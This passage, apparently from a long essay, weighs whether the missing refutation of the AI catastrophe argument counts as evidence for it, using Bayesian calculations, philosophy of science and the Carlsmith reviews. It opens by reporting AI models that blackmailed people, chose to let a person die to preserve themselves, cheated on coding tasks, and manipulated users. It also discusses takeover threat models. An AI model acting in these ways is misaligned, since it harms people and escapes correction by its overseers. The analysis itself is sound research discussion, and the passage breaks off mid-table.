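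They then list six kinds of unusual cases, including a model that blackmailed people, models that chose to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and are recognizably human vices, noting that Hitler was a real person. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a commentator who signs as S.K. answers with a stranger example, a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the book's evidence "weak-ish" but meaningful.

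Neither side had said in advance which behaviors would count as alien and which as human, so each could claim the list as support afterwards. Barnett and colleagues complain of this fault but share it here.

S.K.'s second reply is that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them. An AI that wanted power would therefore gain nothing by acting now, so its good behavior is a weak test of the theory. This seems right, but if good behavior by weak systems doesn't count against the theory, because the theory allows for it, then the fact that the theory has gone unrefuted while systems were weak doesn't count in its favor either.

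### The coin and the Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky had answered the general charge before Barnett and colleagues made it. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. The spokesperson calls this an empirical fact and dismisses any warning as elaborate theory. The spokesperson also calls the warning unfalsifiable, because the person giving it can't say that the scheme will collapse within two years.

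Yudkowsky answers that a swindler would pay early investors too, so no one can use the payouts to tell an honest fund from a fraudulent one. A belief can also have virtues other than being easy to falsify. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. The next flip could refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to assume that coins found in the street always land heads.

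That is correct about one flip, but the example becomes more awkward for Yudkowsky if they keep flipping. The always-heads theory gives each head a probability of 1 and the fair-coin theory gives it one half, so every head doubles the odds of always-heads over a fair coin. Always-heads made the riskier prediction, and after ten heads in a row its odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, even though no flip refuted the fair-coin theory.

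The same reasoning applies to friendly chatbots. If skeptics confidently expected them and proponents thought things could go either way, then every well-behaved new model should move people toward the skeptics' view. If proponents were just as confident that weak systems would be friendly, these models should not shift anyone's view. What proponents expected before the chatbots arrived therefore matters a good deal, and Barnett and colleagues' most damaging claim is that proponents never made this clear.

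The Ponzi comparison also draws on past experience, since investors have seen such schemes collapse before. Yudkowsky's spokesman for good reasoning says that to judge the fund, we have to ask which kinds of investment are common in the world we live in. We have no such record for superintelligences. The essay is a good defense against inferring "false" from "unfalsifiable for now", but it doesn't support counting the argument's survival as evidence in its favor. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post written in response to Barnett and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from the optimistic side. It grants that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable, denies that this makes them wrong, and says that much of the disagreement is due to different priors.

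Some proponents add that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. Barnett has objected that this assumes AI and humanity are two players in a zero-sum game that the AI wants to win, which is what needs to be shown. In the same discussion, someone offered a better comparison, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's color but can say where it will appear in the sky before it hits. A theory that predicts an outcome usually also implies something about what happens before it, so it is reasonable to ask proponents what their theory implies.

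### Refuting the argument without waiting for the disaster

It may be possible to refute the argument for a prediction before anyone can test the prediction, as Barnett and colleagues themselves show. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has power, just as nobody could have predicted that natural selection would produce creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection shapes behavior only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think this makes it more like learning in a human brain, and people raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest reliably come to condemn it too.

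If they are right, they have found a flaw in a main support for premise 3, that the systems' goals will differ from what people want. People can check this without building a superintelligence. S.K. pointed out in reply that people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway. This quick reply doesn't settle much, but it answers an argument about a premise, which would be impossible if the AI risk argument were compatible with everything.

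The two sides also disagree about premise 5, that people will not be able to correct or stop the systems in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must get a superintelligence right on the first try, because all their testing happens while the systems are still too weak to be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues see a long middle stretch in which AI systems would be strong enough to show problems but weak enough for people to correct them. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which also couldn't take over the world. S.K. doubts that people would notice the problems, and cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company goes from one version to the next without noticing that an intermediate system has acquired the wrong goals.

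The charge that nothing could count against the argument is mostly wrong about premise 1, that people will build systems much more capable than themselves. That premise could have come to look doubtful if AI progress had stalled. The charge has some force against premise 5. Tests on weaker systems can be suggestive, but the decisive test comes only when a system is strong enough to resist correction.

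### A reader who can't tell

Somebody still has to judge whether a critique has worked. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to them, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

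Alexander got out of this confusion by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they contradicted one another. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, or giant waves from a meteor strike, and these explanations couldn't all be true. Since most of the theories had to be false and all had seemed practically proven, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on questions of ancient history. He decided to believe the archaeology professors.

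A reader in this position learns nothing from being unable to rebut the AI risk argument. Reading the critics doesn't help either, because the reader's verdict will depend on which reply they read last.

Alexander's other examples are closer to the AI case. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against Bostrom's simulation argument (that we may well be living in a computer simulation), the doomsday argument (that our place in the order of human births suggests humanity's end may be near) or Pascal's Mugging (in which a stranger promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for). He has also never met anyone who fully accepts these arguments and lives accordingly. He thinks this reflects well on the people he knows. They clearly need more than the lack of a refutation to accept an argument.

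A law student who commented on the essay gave a grimmer example, the American eugenics movement, in which nearly everyone had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He wrote no opinion, so the one justice who got it right left no refutation.

Still, Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and reserves this attitude for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. How far it applies to AI risk depends on what the reader knows. Someone who trains neural networks may be a fair judge of the comparison with evolution, but few people know enough to judge all five premises.

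A community can judge an argument better than any single reader, as long as its members have some skill and don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader judges correctly whether an argument is sound 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of 11 readers will then be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each reader is only guessing, the majority will be right half the time, however many readers there are.

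A community can also check claims in ways that don't depend on how convincing an argument sounds. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest medical studies, and then that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors are sensible to wait until a finding has been through repeated studies and meta-analyses, and to rely on organizations that sift the results for them. The AI risk argument has had much less of this checking. Researchers can repeat an experiment on whether today's models cheat, but not one on whether people could stop a superintelligence.

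Deferring to experts is harder here too, because leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe, while archaeologists agreed about Velikovsky. And if everyone took Alexander's advice, nobody would examine strange arguments, so there would be no expert judgment to defer to. Alexander accepts this. He writes that people who lack his caution are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

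### Effort, refutability and skill

Garfinkel questions how much effort critics have made, Barnett and colleagues question whether anything could refute the argument, and Alexander questions the skill of whoever judges the result. Answering one of these objections doesn't answer the others. More critics wouldn't help if nobody could test or fault the premise, and a decisive critique would change little if readers couldn't recognize it as such. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone competent has examined the flawed premise, a 50% chance that the examination could expose the flaw, and a 50% chance that readers would then recognize it. These figures sound fairly generous, but together they give a real flaw only a one in eight chance of having come to light.

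## How to calculate what an unfound flaw is worth

If someone gives the AI risk argument a 30% chance of being sound, and any flaw in it had only a one in eight chance of coming to light, then learning that nobody has refuted the argument should raise their estimate to about 33%. People who disagree about the result can argue about either the 30% or the one in eight.

Imagine 1,000 arguments that look about as convincing as this one, of which 300 are sound and 700 are flawed. Critics study all of them for some years, expose half of the flawed ones, and never mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. That leaves 650 unrefuted arguments, of which 300 are sound, so an unrefuted argument has a 46% chance of being sound.

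The general formula needs two quantities. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a flaw, if there is one, would by now have come to light, meaning that critics found it, published it and convinced competent readers. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that people would by now wrongly regard a sound argument as refuted. A mistaken refutation isn't really a refutation, but onlookers can't tell the difference. They will therefore see no refutation with probability 1 − f if the argument is sound and 1 − d if it is flawed, which gives

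likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The cabin owner's ratio of 9.8 came from the same formula, with d at 90% and f at 2%.

With no false alarms (f = 0), the chance that an unrefuted argument is sound comes out as follows:

| Prior | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| 70% | 72% | 82% | 96% |

The likelihood ratios for the three columns are about 1.1, 2 and 10. Halving the share of flaws that critics would have missed (1 − d) doubles the ratio, so raising d from 90% to 95% strengthens the argument as much as raising it from zero to 50%.

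If Armstrong's 30/70 split is read as likelihood ratios, the failure of counterarguments counted as a factor of about 25 in the argument's favor. Assuming critics would never appear to find a flaw in a sound argument, a factor that large requires them to have had a 96% chance of exposing a flaw if there was one.

The prior also matters. Dardashti and Hartmann point out in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that evidence can confirm a theory, meaning make it more probable, without making it acceptable. Their example is a theory whose probability rises from 1% to 5%. A missing refutation would produce that rise if d were about 81%, which would be a very good search. An argument that started at 1% can survive such a search and still have about a 95% chance of being flawed.

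### Four steps to a refutation

For a flaw to come to light, somebody competent has to read the argument closely, find the flaw, publish it, and persuade other competent readers that it is real. The detection probability is the product of the chances of these steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

d = P(read) × P(found) × P(published) × P(recognized)

Suppose the chances are 80%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Their product, d, is only about 17%, so the lack of a refutation would raise a prior of 30% to 34%. Each of the four chances would have to be about 97% for d to reach 90%, and about 99% for d to reach the 96% that Armstrong's factor requires.

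The product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If only one in five people who find a flaw would publish it, d is at most 20% and the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25, however carefully people read the argument. So it matters a lot whether skeptics who dismiss the argument would write down their reasons. The fact that thousands of researchers know the argument is evidence about the first factor only, and it is weak evidence because people can know an argument without having read it closely.

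The formula also helps with practical questions. A prize for good critiques would raise d if people find flaws and keep them to themselves. It would raise d much less if readers can't recognize a correct critique.

### False alarms

Suppose people would wrongly regard a sound argument as refuted 10% of the time. If d is 90%, this hardly matters, because the likelihood ratio only falls from 10 to 9, and a prior of 30% rises to 79% instead of 81%. If d is 50%, the same prior rises to 44% instead of 46%. If d is also 10%, the ratio is 1, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence either way.

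When f is larger than d, the lack of a refutation counts against the argument. With f at 30% and d at 10%, a 30% prior that the argument is sound falls to 25%. This odd result follows from assuming that sound arguments are more likely than flawed ones to attract an apparent refutation. It is hard to think of a real debate in which critics perform that badly.

False alarms matter more when somebody seems to have refuted the argument. The likelihood ratio for that observation is f / d. If f is zero, an apparent refutation reduces the probability of soundness to zero. If f is 10% and d is 50%, the ratio is one fifth, and a 30% probability of soundness falls to 8%.

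A hostile audience probably raises both rates, because people who want an argument to fail will accept good and bad objections alike. Suppose hostility raises d from 50% to 70% and f from 10% to 30%. An apparent refutation is then weaker evidence, lowering a 30% credence in the argument to 16% instead of 8%. The lack of one is stronger evidence, raising that credence to 50% instead of 44%. This gives some support to Armstrong's view that opponents make good testers, but it depends on hostile readers studying the argument, and hostility may make people less willing to read it.

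### Ten critics, or one critic ten times

The chance of detection should grow with the number of critics. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 20% chance of taking a flaw through all four steps. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. One critic gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, but the ratios multiply, so ten give about 9.3, which raises a prior of 30% to 80%.

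Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to this kind of critic, perhaps because all of them trained in the same field. Each critic catches 40% of the other half. The average critic is as good as before, since 40% of one half is 20% of the whole. But the chance that n critics all miss the flaw is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ

This never falls below one half, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, no matter how many critics there are. The table gives the posterior for a prior of 30%.

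| Number of critics | Independent | Half of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 46% | 41% |
| 10 | 80% | 46% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 46% |

An unlimited number of these correlated critics would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. More generally, if critics are blind to a share h of all flaws, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/h. Armstrong's factor of 25 would require them to be blind to no more than 4% of flaws.

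The same limit applies if critics are independent but write for the same readers. If those readers would fail to recognize half of all real flaws no matter who pointed them out, those flaws will stay hidden from onlookers even if a critic has described them in print.

This arithmetic supports the commenter who told Armstrong that a hundred experts making the same mistaken objection are worth little more than the first few. It also suggests asking a different kind of critic next. After ten correlated critics have found no flaw, an eleventh of the same kind who also finds none raises the posterior by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An outsider who finds none would raise it from 46% to 59%, assuming the outsider catches 40% of the flaws the others can't see and none of the flaws they can.

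In both situations, ten critics have found no flaw, so that result can't tell us which situation we're in. Testing the critics one at a time wouldn't tell us either, since each catches 20% of flaws in both cases. Somebody would have to give several critics the same flawed arguments and see whether they miss the same flaws.

The value of d also depends on how long critics have had to look. If they have a 20% chance of exposing a flaw each year, independently of earlier years, d is 89% after ten years, but only 20% for a premise that proponents added a year ago. The later years add little if people who miss a flaw in the first few years are unlikely ever to notice it.

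### Doubt moves to the neglected premise

So far d has been a single number for the whole argument, but critics rarely examine every part equally. Suppose an argument has two premises, A and B, and someone thinks there is a 40% chance that A contains the only flaw, a 20% chance that B does, and a 40% chance that there is no flaw. Critics have worked hard on A and would have exposed a flaw there 90% of the time. They have mostly neglected B and would have exposed a flaw there 20% of the time. They never report a flaw that doesn't exist.

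| | Before | Chance of no refutation | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A | 40% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Flaw in B | 20% | 80% | 16% | 27% |
| No flaw | 40% | 100% | 40% | 67% |

The products add up to 60%. Dividing each product by 60% gives the last column, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

The probability that the whole argument is sound has risen from 40% to 67%, but the probability that premise B is false has also risen, from 20% to 27%. A flaw in A was originally twice as likely as a flaw in B and is now only a quarter as likely. Critics would have caught nearly all the flaws in A, so most of the flawed arguments that survive are flawed in B. Anyone who becomes surer of every premise because critics have found nothing is therefore making a mistake about B.

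More work on A won't help much. If another independent, equally good search of A found nothing, the chance that the argument is sound would rise from 67% to 71%, and further searches of A could not raise it above 71.4%. Searching B equally well instead, and finding nothing, would raise the chance from 67% to 88%.

The same could happen to the five-premise AI risk argument. If critics find nothing wrong with the claim that AI systems would gain power, a claim they have neglected could become more doubtful, such as the claim that people will be unable to stop those systems.

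### From the argument to its conclusion

Most people care less about the argument than about whether AI is dangerous. A sound argument has a true conclusion, but a flawed one may have a true conclusion too. Let q be the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument is flawed. Then

P(conclusion) = P(sound) + P(flawed) × q

With a prior of 30%, a d of 50% and no false alarms, the lack of a refutation raises the chance that the argument is sound to 46%. If q is 10%, the probability of the conclusion rises from 37% to 52%. If q is 50%, it rises only from 65% to 73%. The lack of a refutation therefore raises the probability less for people who have other reasons to worry about AI. A refutation would also lower it less for them, because it would fall to q rather than zero. Rohin Shah, who accepted most of Garfinkel's criticisms and kept worrying, evidently had a q well above zero.

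The conclusion says only that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. Estimating the chance that it *will* also requires the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound and the probability if it is flawed. Suppose these are 20% and 2%. The same missing refutation that raised the argument's chance of being sound by half then raises the probability of catastrophe only from about 7% to about 10%.

These sums assume that the lack of a refutation affects the conclusion only by making the argument more likely to be sound, which isn't always true. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a flaw in premise A would leave the conclusion 90% likely on other grounds, while a flaw in premise B would mean that the conclusion is false. The conclusion is then 76% likely before anyone looks for flaws and 73% likely after the critics find none. It becomes less likely even though the argument is now more likely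 to be sound, because the critics have mostly ruled out a flaw in A, which would have had little effect on the conclusion.

The figures are extreme, but the AI risk argument has premises of both kinds. If AI systems turn out not to pursue goals, people could still use them to do terrible damage. If people can correct or stop the systems in time, the risk is much smaller.

### When nobody can find an alternative

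Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. Physicists can't yet test string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, because the tests would require far more energy than any laboratory can produce. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because nobody has found a good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, under certain assumptions, the failure to find an alternative is evidence for a theory.

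Their model has four variables:

- **T** is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- **F_A** is the observation that scientists have not yet found an alternative, despite a long and energetic search.
- **Y** is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
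- **D** is the difficulty of finding one, which covers the scientists' cleverness and resources as well as the problem itself.

They need Y because string theory doesn't predict that physicists will fail to find a rival to it, so something else has to connect the failure with the theory. Dardashti and Hartmann explain this with yellow fingers, which are evidence of heart disease because smoking causes both. In the same way, a small number of alternatives would explain why scientists haven't found one, and would make the theory they did find more likely to be right.

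Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. For anyone who already knows Y, learning F_A does not change the probability of T.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes the failure to find one more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller number makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes F_A strictly more likely too.

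Their theorem is that P(T | F_A) is then greater than P(T).

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a theory has either one alternative or nine, and both are equally likely. If it has one, there is a 50% chance that the theory is adequate and a 60% chance that scientists fail to find the alternative. If it has nine, both chances are 10%. The theory therefore starts with a 30% chance of being adequate, and scientists have a 35% chance of finding nothing. If these two events were unrelated, both would happen 10.5% of the time. In fact both happen 15.5% of the time. The extra 5 percentage points are the product of the probabilities of the two cases and the two differences between them:

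0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.05

After the search fails, the theory's probability is 15.5% divided by 35%, or 44%. The general proof adds up products like this one for every pair of possible numbers of alternatives at every level of difficulty. The assumptions guarantee that no product is negative and at least one is positive.

Dawid and colleagues extend the theorem to allow for the possibility, which a skeptic might raise, that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. The result holds for anyone who isn't certain that the number is infinite. Someone who is certain already knows the value of Y and can't learn anything about it from a failed search.

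The model applies fairly directly to missing refutations. Y becomes whether the argument is sound, T becomes its conclusion, F_A becomes the lack of a refutation, and D becomes the difficulty of spotting a flaw. The counterpart of the first assumption fails in the odd case where the conclusion became less likely while the argument became more likely to be sound. In that case, even for someone who knows that the argument is flawed, the lack of a refutation makes a flaw in B more likely, which changes the probability of the conclusion.

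### Or the problem is too hard

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger warn that scientists may fail to find an alternative to a theory because the problem is too complicated for current science, rather than because few alternatives exist. The failure can support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. They write in a summary for the Oxford University Press blog that the argument by itself can't establish how much more probable the theory becomes, and that the increase may be "only a tiny little bit".

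Suppose someone thinks an argument has a 30% chance of being sound, but doesn't know how good its critics are at finding flaws. Theargument's critics are equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of finding a flaw if there is one (d = 0.9), or poor, with a 10% chance (d = 0.1). If no refutation appears, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 46%, and the chance that the critics are poor rises from 50% to 72%. The correct likelihood ratio is 2, calculated from the average d of 0.5. Averaging the separate ratios for good and poor critics, 10 and 1.1, would give 5.6 and greatly overstate the evidence for the argument.

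In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) concedes that the No Alternatives Argument can't be significant in isolation, because scientists may just not have been "diligent or clever enough" to find the alternatives. He thinks a track record can help. If earlier theories in the same field also had no known alternatives and later passed their tests, then the scientists' limitations can't explain the lack of known alternatives, since limited scientists would not keep arriving at the right theory. He also gives weight to a theory that unexpectedly explains things it was not designed to explain. He thinks string theory needs all three kinds of support together.

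The Higgs particle is the best success story. Dawid and colleagues report that from the mid-1980s physicists were fairly sure it existed, because they saw no other way to make particle physics consistent. Researchers at the CERN laboratory found it in 2012. *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment* (De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, 2022) mentions a failure, low-energy supersymmetry, which many physicists favored because it would have explained a suspiciously fine-tuned gap between two energy scales.

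De Baerdemaeker and Dawid's main example shows the error of being too strict about what counts as an alternative. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can account for. Most cosmologists explain this by invisible dark matter, while a small group prefers MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics), which changes the law of motion. Defenders of MOND dismiss dark matter as unfalsifiable, or complain that it matches the galaxies only in finely tuned simulations, and infer that MOND has no real competitor. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that even if dark matter is hard to test with present knowledge, that doesn't make it less likely to exist.

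Proponents of the AI risk argument could make the same mistake by counting a critique only if it addresses every premise or the critic has read the whole literature. A critique that exposes one false premise is enough. If readers refuse to recognize it, they lower d, and the lack of a refutation is weaker evidence than they think.

### What the critics dispute

The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is an obvious weak point, since a complicated problem might also have more possible solutions. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption. On balance, the paper strengthens the result, although it also explores the argument's limits.

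The formula for missing refutations doesn't need the assumption either, because d refers only to flawed arguments and f only to sound ones. But the same issue comes up when someone estimates d. Muddled arguments may be more likely than clear ones both to contain a flaw and to put off the people who could find it. So d depends on how hard critics look at flawed arguments, and how hard they look at arguments in general may be a poor guide to that.

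Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that a theory can gain some probability in this way, but argues that the proof can't guarantee more than a negligible gain. The example with one alternative or nine depended on both being equally likely. If there is instead a 99% chance of nine alternatives, the failed search raises the theory's probability from about 10% to about 12%. Menon thinks people can get a significant result only by choosing implausible initial probabilities, and calls this gerrymandering.

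Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. The disagreement is about how many alternatives scientists should expect before they start looking. Dawid's reply may work for particle physics, which has a long record of theories that passed their tests. It helps proponents of the AI risk argument less, because the past cases that LessWrong users collected don't provide a success rate.

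van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* raises a more basic objection by denying that a theory is more likely to be right when it has fewer alternatives. He argues that scientists don't draw theories like lottery tickets, so having fewer alternatives is no reason to think their theory is more likely to be right. The proof assumes this link, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted that something other than empirical evidence can support a theory, so the proof begs the question against an empiricist.

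He also offers a counterexample with ten rival hypotheses, each with a probability of 10%. The first five imply some background hypothesis, and the other five imply that it is false. When scientists rule out the first hypothesis, the background hypothesis falls from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen counts this fall as further evidence against the four remaining hypotheses that imply the background hypothesis. Each of them ends up at 9.9%, slightly lower than it began, although it has one fewer rival.

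Van Basshuysen's example doesn't work because it counts the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis became less probable because scientists ruled out the first of the ten theories, and counting that result again makes his final probabilities add up to about 101%. Ordinary updating gives each of the nine remaining theories a probability of 11%, and the four that imply the background hypothesis add up to 44%, as they should. He is right, though, that the number of rivals alone doesn't determine how probable a theory is.

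That objection has little force against the calculation for missing refutations. The disputed step in the No Alternatives Argument goes from a theory having few alternatives to the theory being true. The corresponding step here goes from an argument being sound to its conclusion being true, which holds by definition. An empiricist can still dispute the value of d, but d concerns how well critics do their job, which people can study by observation.

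Physicists are often more careful than the formal argument implies. According to *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), cautious scientists seldom claim that a theory is probably true because it has no alternatives. They say instead that it is the best available theory, or the only remaining option. Dardashti and Hartmann add that the failure to find alternatives is evidence only if scientists have seriously tried to explore them, which might require a change in how physicists work. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, agrees that his approach is a reason to pursue rival research programs rather than suppress them. Proponents of the AI risk argument who want its survival to count as evidence have a similar reason to pay for good critics.

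Dawid and colleagues also consider using their argument in philosophy, where people often defend a theory by saying that nobody has found another consistent answer. They think this could work in principle, but "philosophical theories do not have a record of empirical testing", so there are no data for estimating how much support the argument provides. The AI risk argument is only partly philosophical, and events can test some of its premises, but nobody has a collection of earlier arguments about superintelligence that events later vindicated or disproved. Estimates of d will have to come from evidence about the critics, including how much of the argument they have examined and how often they catch flaws that researchers already know about.

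## How hard critics have searched

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. It has also paid people to look for flaws in the case for doing so, through commissioned reviews, a prize contest and a study.

### The Carlsmith reviews

In April 2021 one of its researchers released a draft report. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that by 2070:

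1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, whose goals suit people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
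6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. They multiply to about 5%.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the results with his replies and added two more reviews later. Twelve are now public, and an economist who wrote another declined to publish it. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. These are their figures for steps 3 to 5 and for the whole argument:

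| Reviewer | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith himself | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
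| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | – | over 80% | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest and lowest overall figures differ by a factor of nearly four million. Seven reviewers gave lower figures than Carlsmith, and five gave higher ones. Some of the strongest objections were that he was too optimistic. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the 5% "much too low". He and Daniel Kokotajlo also worried that splitting an argument into many steps makes people underestimate its probability, because they are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100%.

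Nearly every reviewer gave a probability for every step, so critics did not neglect any of them. But Thorstad gave step 3 a chance of one in a thousand and Soares gave it 95%. Soares assumed only that step 1 holds, which can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of them is badly wrong about step 3. The reviewers read the argument, found what they took to be mistakes and published them, but they couldn't convince each other that these were mistakes. Under the detection formula, a flaw doesn't count as detected if half the reviewers see it and the other half deny it.

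Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022, although most reviewers had given lower figures than his. A lot happened in AI during that year, so the reviews may have had little to do with the change.

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of short-term forecasting. By May 2023 their median figures were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps and much lower for the rest (25% for step 4, 5% for step 5 and 40% for step 6). Their overall figure was 1%. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat toward them, but that their written arguments had not moved him much. His move followed conservation of expected evidence, so he was responding to their numbers rather than to any flaw they had pointed out.

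### A prize that nobody could win

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much more money. It planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on judgments about AI that it thought others had "inadequately scrutinized". One of these concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can at a similar cost or less. If AGI arrived by 2070, the Fund saw a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential.

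The Fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its mind about when AGI would arrive, and $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one. A jury of superforecasters could award money to entrants whom the Fund had wrongly passed over. The Fund had heard people say that experts could easily explain what was wrong with this speculation but couldn't be bothered to, and wanted to find out whether this was true.

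The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize never had a winner. In November 2022, more than a month before the deadline, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had led the project, wrote that it was very unlikely anyone would be paid. Arel (2022), in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, described having spent a couple of weeks on research for an entry, with five more weeks planned. The lack of a winner doesn't show that critics tried and failed to refute the argument, because the contest collapsed before entries were due.

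Under the rules, an unclaimed $1.5 million prize would in any case have shown very little about whether the argument was sound. Suppose Beckstead thought that other considerations would leave a 5% chance of catastrophe even if the argument failed. A perfect refutation would then have moved him from 15% to 5%, enough for the smaller prize but not the larger one.

### 135 entries and a panel of insiders

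About ten days after the collapse, Open Philanthropy announced plans for its own contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, invited people to submit work they had begun for the Future Fund. The prizes were much smaller, totaling $225,000.

Under the contest's rules, an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees chose the winners. Two thirds of the score was for changing a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and one third was for clarifying the concepts involved. The judges' initial estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

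David Thorstad, the reviewer who gave the lowest figure for Carlsmith's argument, objected to the contest's judging panel. He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint at most one or two of its own people and fill the other seats with outside experts. He added that it would welcome entries of ordinary academic length, whereas entrants to this contest were warned that the judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that its purpose was to improve Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which outsiders couldn't easily represent. He conceded that the judges might miss an excellent point from people who argue very differently.

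Both had a point. A funder's staff are the right judges of whether they can be persuaded, but an outsider who wants to know whether the argument has a flaw needs judges who would recognize one, and a panel drawn from a single funder is a poor choice for that.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

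| Prize | Winner | Thesis |
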